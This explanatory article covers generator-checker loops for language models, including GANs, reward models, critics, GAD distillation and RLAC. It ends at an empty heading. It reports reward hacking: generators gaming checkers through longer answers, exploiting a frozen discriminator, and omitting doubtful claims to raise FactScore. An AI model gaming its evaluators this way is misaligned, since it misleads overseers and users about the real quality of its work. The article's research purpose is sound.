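# Generator-checker loops for language models, and how they come to optimise for the checker

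## What a generator-checker loop is

In a generator-checker loop, one model produces an output, a separate checker evaluates it, and the evaluation shapes what the model produces next. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these loops both in training, where the evaluation changes the model itself, and in everyday operation, where it only guides the work in progress. The pattern derives from generative adversarial networks, an older technique in which two neural networks train against each other. Developers use the loops largely to save money. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) describes the common template, in which a generator proposes candidates and a cheap verifier scores them, replacing a ground-truth test that would cost too much to run on every attempt. Replacing the test creates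 a problem, because the loop ends when the checker accepts an output, even if the checker is wrong and the work is bad.

Suppose a language model drafts a college application essay. A second model, working from a written list of criteria, gives the draft 6 out of 10 and lists its faults: a generic opening and no concrete detail in the second paragraph. The first model rewrites the essay using those notes, the second evaluates the new version, and they repeat this until the second model lists no faults. The model that writes is the *generator*. The *checker* is whatever evaluates its work, whether by a score, a verdict or written objections. The list of criteria is the *rubric*, and the stopping rule is to end when the checker finds no faults. The applicant wants *true quality*, meaning an essay that a good reader would admire, but nothing in the loop measures this directly.

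Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, ran almost exactly this loop with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since superseded. They started from 23 human-written application essays and gave the generator and checker the same rubric, which covered conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style. The same model played both roles, with different instructions for each. Each run lasted five rounds regardless of the checker's output. Three human annotators then graded each version on the same rubric, without seeing the exchange that produced it. Their grades never fed back into the loop, so they served as a *held-out check*, a measure of true quality that neither the generator nor the checker is shown or trained on.

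Loops in practical use rarely run for a fixed number of rounds. In *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), a short code recipe from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, the loop ends only when the checker returns a pass, which it may do only if the output meets all the criteria and it has no further suggestions. In the recipe's example, a small programming task, the checker judged the core algorithm correct but still sent the first attempt back over error handling, type hints and missing documentation. Requiring no further suggestions can therefore be a demanding standard or merely a fussy one. The commercial version, described in Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, adds a cap of three rounds by default and twenty at most. A run that reaches its cap without passing ends with the result "max_iterations_reached" instead of "satisfied", and the user gets the last draft.

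### How the checker's signal acts on the generator

A checker can influence the final output by choosing among finished samples, prompting a revision, or changing the generator's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how a model responds).

The simplest loop uses the checker to choose among answers. The generator produces N answers to one prompt, the checker scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that this method, best-of-N sampling, does not change the model. The checker's scores on one prompt therefore have no effect on the answers the model generates for the next.

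The essay loop works by revision in context. The checker's remarks are added to the generator's context window, the text a model can read as it writes, and the generator uses them to write the next draft. The weights stay fixed here too, so the effect lasts only as long as the session. How much revision adds to simply choosing among outputs depends on what the checker sends back. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) describes a layout generator that can receive either "False" alone or "False" with the reason for the failure. If it receives only "False", the generator can do little but produce another layout, which is close to plain resampling.

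Written criteria and remarks steer the generator more strongly, sometimes in directions the user doesn't want. An engineer at Anthropic ran 5 to 15 rounds of this kind on web-page designs. Scores generally rose, but the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one, and a stray phrase in the criteria about "museum quality" pushed the designs toward one look. These preferences reflect one person's taste, but the engineer had calibrated the checker to that same taste.

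Training makes the checker's influence permanent. In plain words: sample several outputs, score them, and adjust the weights so that the better ones become more likely and the worse ones less likely, then repeat over a great many prompts. Three names recur:

- Policy gradients are the general family. They move the weights θ by an amount proportional to A · ∇ log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the model's probability of giving output y to prompt x, and A, the advantage, is how far the output's score beat a baseline.
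- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) takes as its baseline the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to avoid training a separate network to estimate that baseline.
- DPO (direct preference optimisation) needs no scores during training. It starts from pairs of outputs in which a person or a checker has already preferred one, and raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the other, measured against a frozen copy of the original model.

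Suppose a checker scores four answers to a maths problem 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO subtracts the mean, 0.25, from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the right answer an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more like the answers "marked as correct", as Lambert puts it. If the checker had given the 1 to a wrong answer, training would have reinforced that answer just as strongly.

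In rejection sampling, trainers draw perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt, keep the highest scorers, and fine-tune the generator on them. Without the fine-tuning, the procedure is best-of-N, which chooses among answers but doesn't train the generator.

Revisions can also be used for training. The method in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) creates a preference pair only when the checker's feedback leads the generator to turn a wrong solution into a right one. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trains the generator by reinforcement learning inside a revise-with-feedback loop. The generator's first attempts, made with no checker present, also improved, even though it could have come to rely on feedback to fix them. The reward came from comparing the final answer with a known solution. The checker only supplied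 feedback, so the generator received no reward for satisfying it.

### What each kind of checker measures

The literature uses the names for checkers loosely. The question that each kind answers is a better guide than the label.

| Checker | Question | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | Does it look like the reference? | A probability that the output came from the reference set |
| Reward model | Would people prefer it? | A number |
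| Critic | What is wrong with it? | Specific faults, usually in words |
| Verifier | Is it correct? | A verdict, or a probability of correctness |
| Judge | How well does it meet these instructions? | A rating or a choice between two outputs, often with reasons |

A discriminator learns to distinguish the generator's outputs from reference outputs, and it has no other measure of quality. A reward model learns from comparisons between answers. In the standard form that Lambert sets out, the probability that people prefer answer i to answer j is σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where r is the model's score and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. A reward model is therefore better suited to ranking answers than to determining whether one is good enough to end the loop.

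Verifiers range from ordinary programs, such as a test suite or a proof checker, to models trained on solutions labelled right or wrong. Lambert distinguishes models that predict whether the final answer is correct from models that assess whether each reasoning step is sound. The first kind can give a full score to an answer that is correct only by luck.

A judge differs from the rest in how it is built. It is a language model prompted or trained to rate outputs, so it can stand in for most of the others. The judge in the essay experiment gave scores and also did a critic's work by writing out weaknesses and suggestions. In reinforcement learning, "critic" also means a network that predicts how much reward is still to come. This network helps with the training calculations and does not look for faults. It is the "critic model" that GRPO does without.

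### Adversarial and merely critical checkers

In an adversarial game, one side gains when the other loses. Training rewards a discriminator for spotting the generator's outputs and rewards the generator for getting them past the discriminator, so improvement in either puts pressure on the other. Many loops called "adversarial" do not work this way. A prompted reviewer's weights do not change when it misses a fault, and it is not penalised for reporting no faults.

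The web-design loop at Anthropic was inspired by generative adversarial networks, but a later version for building whole applications kept little of their adversarial game. Before each stretch of work, the generator and checker negotiated a written contract on what would count as done. The checker was a Claude model with instructions, and by the engineer's account such a model tends to judge the output of other language models generously. In early runs it reported real problems and then approved the work anyway. The engineer pushed it to be stricter by reading the logs, looking for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewriting the instructions several times.

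A discriminator in an adversarial game is a *co-trained checker*, because it retrains on the generator's new outputs. A prompted reviewer is a *frozen checker*, which tends to miss the same kinds of errors in the fifteenth round as in the first. Telling it to be ruthless may raise its threshold but doesn't reward it for catching errors. Training against a frozen reward model is similarly one-sided, because only the generator adapts. A prompted reviewer can still be useful, since the same engineer found it far easier to make a separate checker sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

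### True quality, metric gaming and false acceptance

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r\*(x, y) for what developers want from output y to prompt x, and r̃(x, y) for the score that stands in for it. The difference, r\* − r̃, is the "proxy gap". *Metric gaming* occurs when the checker's score rises while true quality stalls or falls, which tends to happen when a generator optimises hard against an imperfect score. It is more often called reward hacking, and "reward gaming", "reward overoptimisation" and "specification gaming" are closely related terms.

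Definitions of optimising for the checker vary in strictness. One formal definition that Wang and colleagues cite requires true quality to fall, whereas Pan and colleagues count any significant divergence between the checker's scores and human scores. The looser definition seems more useful for loops, because someone who pays for five rounds of revision that improve only the score has wasted money even if true quality hasn't fallen.

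None of the definitions here requires intent. If a generator's essays grow longer because length scores well, that is metric gaming, whether or not the model represents the checker. Gaming doesn't require training either. In Pan and colleagues' GPT-3.5 runs, no weights changed, but in the last round the human scores dropped while the checker's scores stayed high.

True quality is often hard to measure, even in an experiment. Hegazy and colleagues test their method on protein design, using the fast structure predictor ESMFold as the checker and AlphaFold 3, which needs more compute, as ground truth. But AlphaFold 3 is also a predictor. In such studies, "true" quality usually means the best measurement the researchers could practically obtain.

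Where outputs are simply right or wrong, a single check has four possible results:

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Correct acceptance: the loop ends with good work | False rejection: the loop spends another round |
| **Output is wrong** | False acceptance: the loop ends with bad work | Correct rejection: the generator tries again |

An overly strict checker adds an extra round, while a lenient one ends the loop with the bad version still in place, as Nowicki and Bhat (2026) observe in *Outcomes*, published for Anthropic. In a run they describe, a generator wrote a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars, and a separate checker opened every cited source and tested the brief against a seven-item rubric. The checker rejected the first draft for two gaps. It rejected the second because the draft cited a press release for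 a charging company's net loss, where the rubric required an annual or quarterly report. It accepted the third, about thirteen minutes after the start. The press release was on the securities regulator's own website, so a rubric that required only a link to that site would have let it through, and the loop would have ended a round early with a worse brief. Nowicki and Bhat also warn that the default failure is a checker that approves everything.

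The *false-acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs (the bottom row of the table) that the checker accepts. Hegazy and colleagues instead control the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The two can differ widely, because the false discovery rate also depends on the share of outputs that are wrong to begin with, which varies with the generator and the difficulty of the task. For example, if a checker accepts 25% of wrong outputs and 95% of right ones, then given 80 right outputs and 20 wrong ones, it accepts 76 and 5, so about 6% of what it accepts is wrong. Given 20 right and 80 wrong, the same checker accepts 19 and 20, so more than half of what it accepts is wrong.

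Repeated attempts make the checker more likely to accept a wrong draft. If a generator keeps producing wrong drafts and each has an independent 25% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one gets through within five rounds is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. That figure assumes the generator does not use earlier verdicts. Hegazy and colleagues caution that a generator that adapts to those verdicts can search for candidates that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

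## Discriminators that tell model text from reference text

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the loop in which a generator trains against a discriminator in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, each forcing the other to improve until the fake money passes for real. Their networks produced small images of digits, faces and objects. Text proved much harder, and for years adversarial training produced worse text than ordinary training did. The approach returned in 2025 as a way to train small chatbots to imitate large ones.

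### The game and its best discriminator

Write p(x) for the probability that the reference source produces output x, and q(x) for the probability that the generator does. D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x came from the reference. Both networks train on a single quantity, V, which the discriminator's updates raise and the generator's updates lower:

min over G, max over D: V = E_{x∼p}[log D(x)] + E_{x∼q}[log(1 − D(x))]

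Here E stands for an average. The first term is high when the discriminator gives reference outputs a high probability, and the second is high when it gives the generator's outputs a low one. V would be 0 if the discriminator separated the two perfectly, and it is −log 4, or about −1.39, if the discriminator assigns ½ to every output.

For a fixed generator, a short calculation gives the best possible discriminator. A single output x contributes p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 − D(x)), and therefore

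D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

Dividing D by 1 − D gives the odds that x is a reference output. The denominators cancel and leave p(x)/q(x), so the log-odds are log(p(x)/q(x)). *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes the optimal discriminator as a local density ratio, which compares how often the two sources produce each output.

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The reference gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the generator starts with A at 20% and B at 80%. The best discriminator then gives A a score of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8 and B a score of 0.2, so the generator can raise its score by answering A more often. The table shows this shift, with the discriminator retrained to its optimum in each row.

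| Generator answers A | D(A) | D(B) | Log-odds of A | Log-odds of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 0.80 | 0.20 | +1.39 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | +0.47 | −0.92 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.46 | 0.80 | −0.17 | +1.39 |

The signal shrinks as the generator approaches the reference and disappears when the two match, because both answers then score ½. If the generator overshoots, the signal reverses and favours B.

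Goodfellow and colleagues show that the same holds for whole distributions. With the best discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two are identical. In the example, V starts at about −1.00 and falls to −1.39 at the match. They also prove that q converges to p if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and training can adjust q directly. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) repeats the second condition. Real training adjusts a network's weights instead of q, so the proof doesn't cover it.

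Developers do not train the discriminator to its optimum before each generator update, because that would take too much computation. Goodfellow and colleagues alternated one discriminator update with one generator update. They also changed the generator's objective. Early in training, the generator's outputs are so easy to spot that D is close to 0 for all of them, where log(1 − D) is nearly flat and gives the generator almost no guidance. They therefore trained the generator to maximise log D, which has the same end point but gives much stronger gradients at this stage.

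### A reward for resemblance

The formula p/(p + q) contains no term for quality, so the generator becomes as good or as bad as its reference. If A is a popular misconception and B is the truth, the numbers in the table stay the same, and training takes the generator from 80% correct answers to 20%. If A is the right answer, training improves the generator but also teaches it the reference's 20% error rate.

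The reference also limits how much the generator can improve. An excellent third answer that never appears in the reference has p = 0, so the best discriminator scores it 0. The last row of the table shows a milder case, in which the generator gives A 95% of the time. If A is correct, this generator is better than the reference, yet the discriminator now favours B and pushes the generator back towards more errors. A generator can still beat its reference on some other measure during training, but the game doesn't reward that.

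A discriminator rewards text for resembling the reference set, so the choice of references largely determines what counts as quality. Resemblance is a useful target when the references are much better than anything the generator produces, and it becomes less useful as the generator catches up. The discriminator can also rely on any feature that separates model text from reference text, including ones no reader cares about, such as punctuation habits.

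### The early text GANs

A language model learns by predicting the next word of real text, but when it generates text, it has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes. Researchers called this mismatch exposure bias and suspected that it caused incoherent text. They wanted adversarial training for text partly because a generative adversarial network (GAN) trains the generator on its own output, which should remove the mismatch.

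Training a generator against a discriminator is harder with text than with images, because the generator produces text by sampling words. With images, the discriminator's gradient shows how to change each pixel slightly to make the picture look more real, and training adjusts the generator's weights accordingly. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out that a slight change to a word makes little sense, since the vocabulary probably has no word that corresponds to it. Sampling picks one word from a list, and the gradient can't pass back through that choice. A discriminator that scores only finished texts also doesn't show which words helped.

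SeqGAN avoided both problems by using policy gradients, which need only a score for each output. The generator writes a sequence, and its reward is the probability the discriminator gives that the text is real. To credit individual words, the method has the generator complete the text several times from each position and averages the discriminator's scores for the completions. After updating the generator, it retrains the discriminator on the new outputs. Both networks first go through ordinary training, in which the generator learns from real text and the discriminator learns to tell that text from the generator's early attempts.

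Seventy experts on Chinese poetry judged whether a person or a machine had written each of 60 poems. They judged 54% of SeqGAN's poems to be human-written, compared with 42% of those from an ordinarily trained generator and 60% of the real ones, though each group had only 20 poems. Yu and colleagues also found that the results depended heavily on the balance between the generator and the discriminator. When they updated the generator many times for each update of the discriminator, the discriminator fell behind and its scores gradually became misleading.

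A discriminator that falls behind can also cause *mode collapse*, in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of output found in the reference set. In the two-answer example, suppose the discriminator stays at the first row, with 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. A generator that matches the reference would average 0.68, while one that always answers A would average 0.8, so the generator scores higher by dropping B altogether. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this in 2014, calling it "the Helvetica scenario" and attributing it to training the generator too much without updating the discriminator.

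*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that evaluations of text GANs had largely missed the loss of variety. One standard test used a fixed network as the source of "real" text and scored a generator's sequences by how probable they were under that network, with lower scores being better. SeqGAN scored 8.74 and a later GAN, LeakGAN, scored 7.04. An ordinarily trained model scored 9.40 at its default temperature, a sampling setting that makes a model favour its most probable words when lowered. At a temperature of 0.4, the same model scored 5.50, better than any of the GANs. At 0.001 it got the best score of all, 4.58, even though a model repeats a single sequence at that temperature, because the test does not measure variety.

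To fix this, they compared models on both quality and variety across a range of temperatures. They ran 300 trials to find good settings for their own GAN and 50 for the ordinary model. On real news text, the ordinary model offered a better trade-off than every GAN they tested, and on synthetic data only one variant, which trains the two networks cooperatively, matched it. They also found that the generator's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. The GANs had seemed to write better partly because they wrote less varied text, which lowering the temperature also achieves without extra training. Most of the official GAN code they tried was prone to extreme mode collapse.

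*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) considerably narrowed the gap between adversarial and ordinary training. It slightly beat ordinary training on one combined measure of quality and variety, though by another measure the ordinary model's text seemed more varied. *Branch-GAN* (Carlsson, Broberg and colleagues, 2024) applied adversarial training to models already trained on a large body of text. Human raters judged the continuations of its one-billion-parameter model to be at least as good as the original Wikipedia text 69% of the time, though most of these judgements were ties. The figure for an ordinary model almost seven times larger was 24%. The adversarially trained model's output became more readable, but the model also became considerably worse at predicting real text, so it fit the reference text as a whole less well.

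### Generative Adversarial Distillation

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2025) revived the discriminator for distillation, where the goal is to make a small "student" model imitate a larger "teacher". When the teacher is a commercial product, developers usually get only its text, not the probabilities behind it. The standard approach is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers. The paper's method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), also has the student write its own answers and trains a discriminator to tell them from the teacher's.

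The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, which answered 200,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. The students were open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each discriminator began as a copy of its student, with an extra output layer that gives one number for a prompt and its answer. It trains on the Bradley-Terry loss,

−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer)),

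which has the same form as the standard loss for reward models. If the teacher's answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13; if it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. Unlike in a reward model's training, though, the label depends only on who wrote the answer, so the teacher's answer counts as the winner even when the student's is better.

The density ratio also determines the best discriminator under this loss. When one model wrote answer a and the other wrote answer b, the odds that a is the teacher's are p(a)q(b) to p(b)q(a). The logarithm of those odds is log(p(a)/q(a)) − log(p(b)/q(b)), so the best discriminator's score for an answer is log(p/q), plus a constant that can differ between prompts but cancels in every comparison. In the two-answer example, A starts 2.77 points ahead of B, and the gap falls to zero when the student matches the teacher.

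Training starts with a warm-up of one pass through the data. The student learns from the teacher's answers by plain fine-tuning, while the discriminator trains on the same prompts with the Bradley-Terry loss. Over the next two passes, the student and discriminator take turns updating. For each batch, the student writes eight answers per prompt, the discriminator scores them, and GRPO makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The discriminator then trains on the same eight answers, each paired with the teacher's answer. Training the 14-billion-parameter student took about 30 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

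Both warm-ups helped. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 50.8 on the main test with the full method. Skipping only the student's warm-up lowered the score to 49.7, which Chi and colleagues attribute to a discriminator that could tell the two models apart too easily. Skipping only the discriminator's warm-up lowered it to 49.0, slightly below plain fine-tuning. Giving the 3-billion-parameter student a larger, 7-billion-parameter discriminator reduced its score from 48.9 to 47.8. Replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with the older real-or-fake classification loss lowered that student's score by about as much.

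These scores come from a judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which writes its own answer to each test prompt, then rates that answer and the student's out of 10. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used the same test, defines the score as the student's rating divided by the sum of the two ratings, times 100, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. The results below are for 500 held-out prompts from the same collection of conversations. Length is the average number of tokens, the word-pieces that models read and write.

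| Model | Before | Plain fine-tuning | GAD | Length, plain | Length, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7, with an average length of 329 tokens. GAD beat plain fine-tuning for all five students, and also on three other sets of prompts, where plain fine-tuning sometimes made a student worse than before. The differences are small but not trivial. If GPT-4o's answer gets an 8, a score of 49.2 corresponds to a rating of about 7.7, and 50.8 to about 8.3.

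The 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.1, higher than its teacher, which looks odd for a method that rewards resemblance. Length may explain part of the difference, because the student's answers were a third longer than the teacher's and the instructions to GPT-4o list "level of detail" among the qualities to rate. Adversarial training clearly lengthened the student's answers, since the original model averaged only 322 tokens on these prompts, although Chi and colleagues say that GAD keeps the original model's length distribution.

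Chi and colleagues also used GPT-4o to choose which models to report. They saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model, every 50 steps, and for each experiment reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers were of acceptable length. Picking the best of many noisy scores tends to inflate the result. They applied the same rule to plain fine-tuning, so it need not favour GAD, but the reported gain is still measured by GPT-4o, the model used for the selection.

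The human ratings are better evidence because they were not used in training or in choosing checkpoints. Annotators compared answers from three of the GAD students with answers from the same models before distillation and after plain fine-tuning. In almost every comparison, GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time. These results support an improvement over plain fine-tuning, but they don't show how much of it comes from length, since people can also prefer longer answers.

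Neither kind of rating would reveal a loss of variety, which is a concern given the history of text GANs, because both compare answers one prompt at a time. In a toy experiment with ten possible outputs, Chi and colleagues found that GAD concentrated on the parts of the teacher's distribution that the student could reach, while plain fine-tuning spread the student over the whole distribution. They consider this concentration an advantage for distillation. It may well be for a chatbot that needs one good answer, but less so for a model that has to write many different stories. Although the plain fine-tuned student scored lower than the GAD student, it shared more short phrases with the teacher, so the two methods seem to copy different aspects of the teacher.

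### Freezing the discriminator

Chi and colleagues also tested whether the discriminator needs to keep training. For the frozen version, they fine-tuned a student for one pass through the data, trained a discriminator for two passes on that student's answers, and then froze the discriminator and used it as an ordinary reward model. After about 300 steps, the student had begun to exploit it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, about four times the teacher's average and close to the limit of 1,536. When the discriminator kept training alongside the student, there was no comparable jump in length during the rest of training.

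This is the same stale-discriminator problem as in the two-answer example, on a larger scale. The frozen discriminator had learned to tell the teacher's answers from the student's early ones. Presumably few of those early answers were 1,300 tokens long, so it had little basis for scoring answers of that length, and it could not learn from them when the student began to write them. Retraining the discriminator with the long answers as examples of student text lowers their scores. The training data sometimes also includes a pool of the generator's past outputs, which helps keep the discriminator stable.

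The comparison is good evidence that a frozen discriminator can fail quickly and that retraining prevented this particular failure. Length is easy to track, but other kinds of gaming could leave it unchanged. Retraining evidently limited the drift towards longer answers without stopping it. In Chi and colleagues' own figures, the students' answers in the co-trained version still ran 13% to 33% longer than the teacher's. An ideal discriminator would have penalised that, so their report of "no sign of reward hacking" seems too strong.

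### Later tests of the method

In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained GAD students again, with one adversarial pass instead of two and a different judge, Qwen2.5-72B. The advantage over plain fine-tuning was smaller and less consistent. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, GAD raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's score on the chatbot prompts from 47.1 to 48.4, but lowered a 1-billion-parameter Llama student's from 43.0 to 42.6. A third judge, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the GAD version of the Qwen student a slightly higher average score than the plain version, but preferred its answers to the judge's own reference answers only 50% of the time, against 55% for the plain version. The shorter training may account for some of this, but the size of GAD's benefit evidently depends on the judge and the student.

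Cui and colleagues trace part of the weakness to the Bradley-Terry loss. GRPO learns from differences among the student's eight answers to a prompt, but the loss only trains the discriminator to score the teacher's answer above them. Cui and colleagues prove that, for a given average score across the eight, the loss is lowest when all eight scores are equal. Equal scores would leave GRPO nothing to learn from, and nearly equal ones are almost as bad, because GRPO divides by their spread, which magnifies any noise. The scores need not become equal in practice, though, since a discriminator that has to work across many prompts still benefits from scoring teacher-like answers higher. In the paper's GAD run, about 8.5% of the groups of eight answers had a very small spread in scores, and that share was almost the same at the end of adversarial training as at the start.

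Their modified method adds a penalty that keeps the eight scores apart, then widens the larger gaps before GRPO uses the scores. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 50.2 under the Qwen judge, and its answers averaged 328 tokens, almost exactly the teacher's length. Ten human annotators also preferred the modified method's answers to those from GAD and from plain fine-tuning. This suggests that GAD's longer answers were a side effect of a noisy reward and that the student did not need them to score well.

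Chen and colleagues question whether distillation needs a discriminator. Their method collects the student's own answers once, before any training, and pairs each with the teacher's answer to the same prompt. After a short warm-up, it trains the student with DPO to prefer the teacher's answer. The method matched or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set, by 0.9 points on average. These scores again come from GPT-4o, and Chen and colleagues took GAD's from the original paper, so small differences between the two methods don't mean much. The saving in time is much stronger evidence, since training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student took about 4 hours instead of 40.

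The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 49.2 when its own answers were used as the losing side, but 48.0 when Chen and colleagues substituted answers from another small model. Replacing the student's original answers with fresh ones partway through training also lowered the score, to 48.5 or 47.8 depending on when they did it. They explain that the student had improved by then, so its new answers were no longer reliably worse than the teacher's. They limit their claim to small students for the same reason. At around 72 billion parameters or more, a student's own answers may rival the teacher's, and training it to avoid all of them would sometimes teach it to avoid good ones.

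## Critics and verifiers trained to find faults

A discriminator learns to tell who wrote a text, so it learns to notice only the faults that help identify the author. In a second kind of game, the checker is rewarded for finding real faults in the generator's output, and the generator is rewarded for leaving none to find. This game needs a way to decide whether a reported fault is real, because rewarding every report would teach the checker to report as many faults as possible, including invented ones.

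*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of computer code. The more problems a critique listed, the more likely it was to include a real bug, and models that invented bugs more often also caught more of the real ones. By varying a penalty on length, the researchers could get critiques that caught more real bugs or critiques that invented fewer, but not both. Invented faults are harmful in a loop because the generator uses its next round, or its next weight update, to correct something that was right.

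### RLAC: one suspected fault at a time

*RLAC* (Wu et al., 2025), short for reinforcement learning with adversarial critic, starts from the difficulty of checking everything in a model's output. An eight-sentence biography makes about 30 separate factual claims, and a program may have to handle an unlimited range of inputs. Training needs thousands of outputs, so checking every claim in every biography takes a lot of work, and checking every program on all possible inputs is impossible.

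Write R(s, a, c) for the result of checking output a, written for prompt s, against criterion c. It is 1 if the output satisfies the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. An output is fully correct only if it satisfies every criterion, which means that the product of all the results is 1. A single 0 makes the whole product 0, so the product always equals the smallest result:

∏_c R(s, a, c) = min_c R(s, a, c)

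If 2 of a biography's 30 claims are false, both sides equal 0, and they become 1 only when the generator has corrected both claims. It is therefore enough to check the worst criterion, as long as something can find it. RLAC trains a critic for this job. The critic reads the prompt and the output and names one criterion that the output probably fails. This gives the objective

max over generator, min over critic: E[R(s, a, c)]

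where the generator writes a, the critic picks c, and E is the average over prompts, outputs and picks. With a perfect critic, the best generator is the same as for the original goal. A real critic sometimes picks a true claim when a false one is sitting two sentences away, and the faulty output then scores 1.

The critic's instructions contain a worked example, a four-sentence biography of Albert Einstein that gives his birthplace as New York City. The critic should return a reason (Einstein was born in Ulm, Germany), the number of the faulty sentence, and the false claim in no more than eight words. A separate validator, which does not change during training, then checks that the sentence makes this claim. Without that step, the critic could earn rewards by inventing false claims that the biography doesn't make. Next, the validator checks the claim against Wikipedia, using part of FactScore,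 a tool that measures the share of a text's claims that are correct. The claim is false, so the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. If the critic had picked the sentence about Einstein developing the theory of relativity, the validator would have found the claim true and the rewards would have been reversed.

Some cases are less clear. The same biography credits Einstein's Nobel Prize to his discovery of the photoelectric effect, when the prize was for the law that governs it. Whether a validator would mark that claim as false depends on how strict it is.

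In each round of training, the generator wrote ten biographies of each of 120 people, and the critic named four suspect claims per biography, for a total of 4,800 validator calls. DPO then trained the generator to prefer biographies whose suspect claims had passed validation, and the critic to prefer accusations that the validator had confirmed. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writing eight-sentence biographies of 50 other people.

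| Training | Correct claims | False claims | FactScore | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Fixed reward model (ArmoRM) | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every claim (FactTune-FS) | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The saving in validator calls is more impressive than the improvement in FactScore, which is small for a test on biographies of 50 people. FactScore was also both the validator in training and the measure of success. FactTune-FS trained on the same tool, so its comparison with RLAC is fair, but neither score is a fully held-out check. RLAC's biographies still contain three false claims on average, so most of them presumably fail the derivation's original requirement that every claim be true.

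For code, the critic writes a test input intended to break the program. The validator runs the program and a reference solution on that input, and a difference in their outputs counts as a fault. RLAC trained on 2,000 problems, about 9% of the number used by the methods it was compared with. It ran 192,000 tests, while AceCoder-Rule, which runs a full set of tests on every program, ran 7.86 million. RLAC's average score over a group of coding benchmarks was slightly higher, at 53.2, compared with 52.3 for AceCoder-Rule and 50.8 for the model before this training. When the starting model had already been tuned to follow instructions, the scores were 56.6, 55.9 and 55.1 respectively.

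The validator for code is less independent than Wikipedia, because a language model wrote the reference solutions. Wu and colleagues kept only solutions that did almost perfectly on the dataset's existing tests. But the critic is meant to find unusual inputs, including ones that those tests may not cover, and the reference solution could also be wrong on those inputs.

Two further biography experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model separate the roles of the validator and the critic. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, FactScore fell to 0.607, slightly below the untrained model's 0.619. When they restored the validator but froze the critic, FactScore rose to 0.825, higher than the 0.817 of full RLAC. The generator trained with the frozen critic achieved this by writing less, averaging 17.8 correct claims per biography, compared with 19.6 before training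 and 21.6 with full RLAC. FactScore measures only the share of claims that are correct, so a generator can raise it by leaving out doubtful claims.

The frozen critic also became less useful as training went on. In the coding experiments, the share of its tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the co-trained critic's share stayed above 39%. A reliable validator could confirm that the frozen critic's claims of error were wrong, but it could not supply better ones.

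### The loophole in rewarding a verdict

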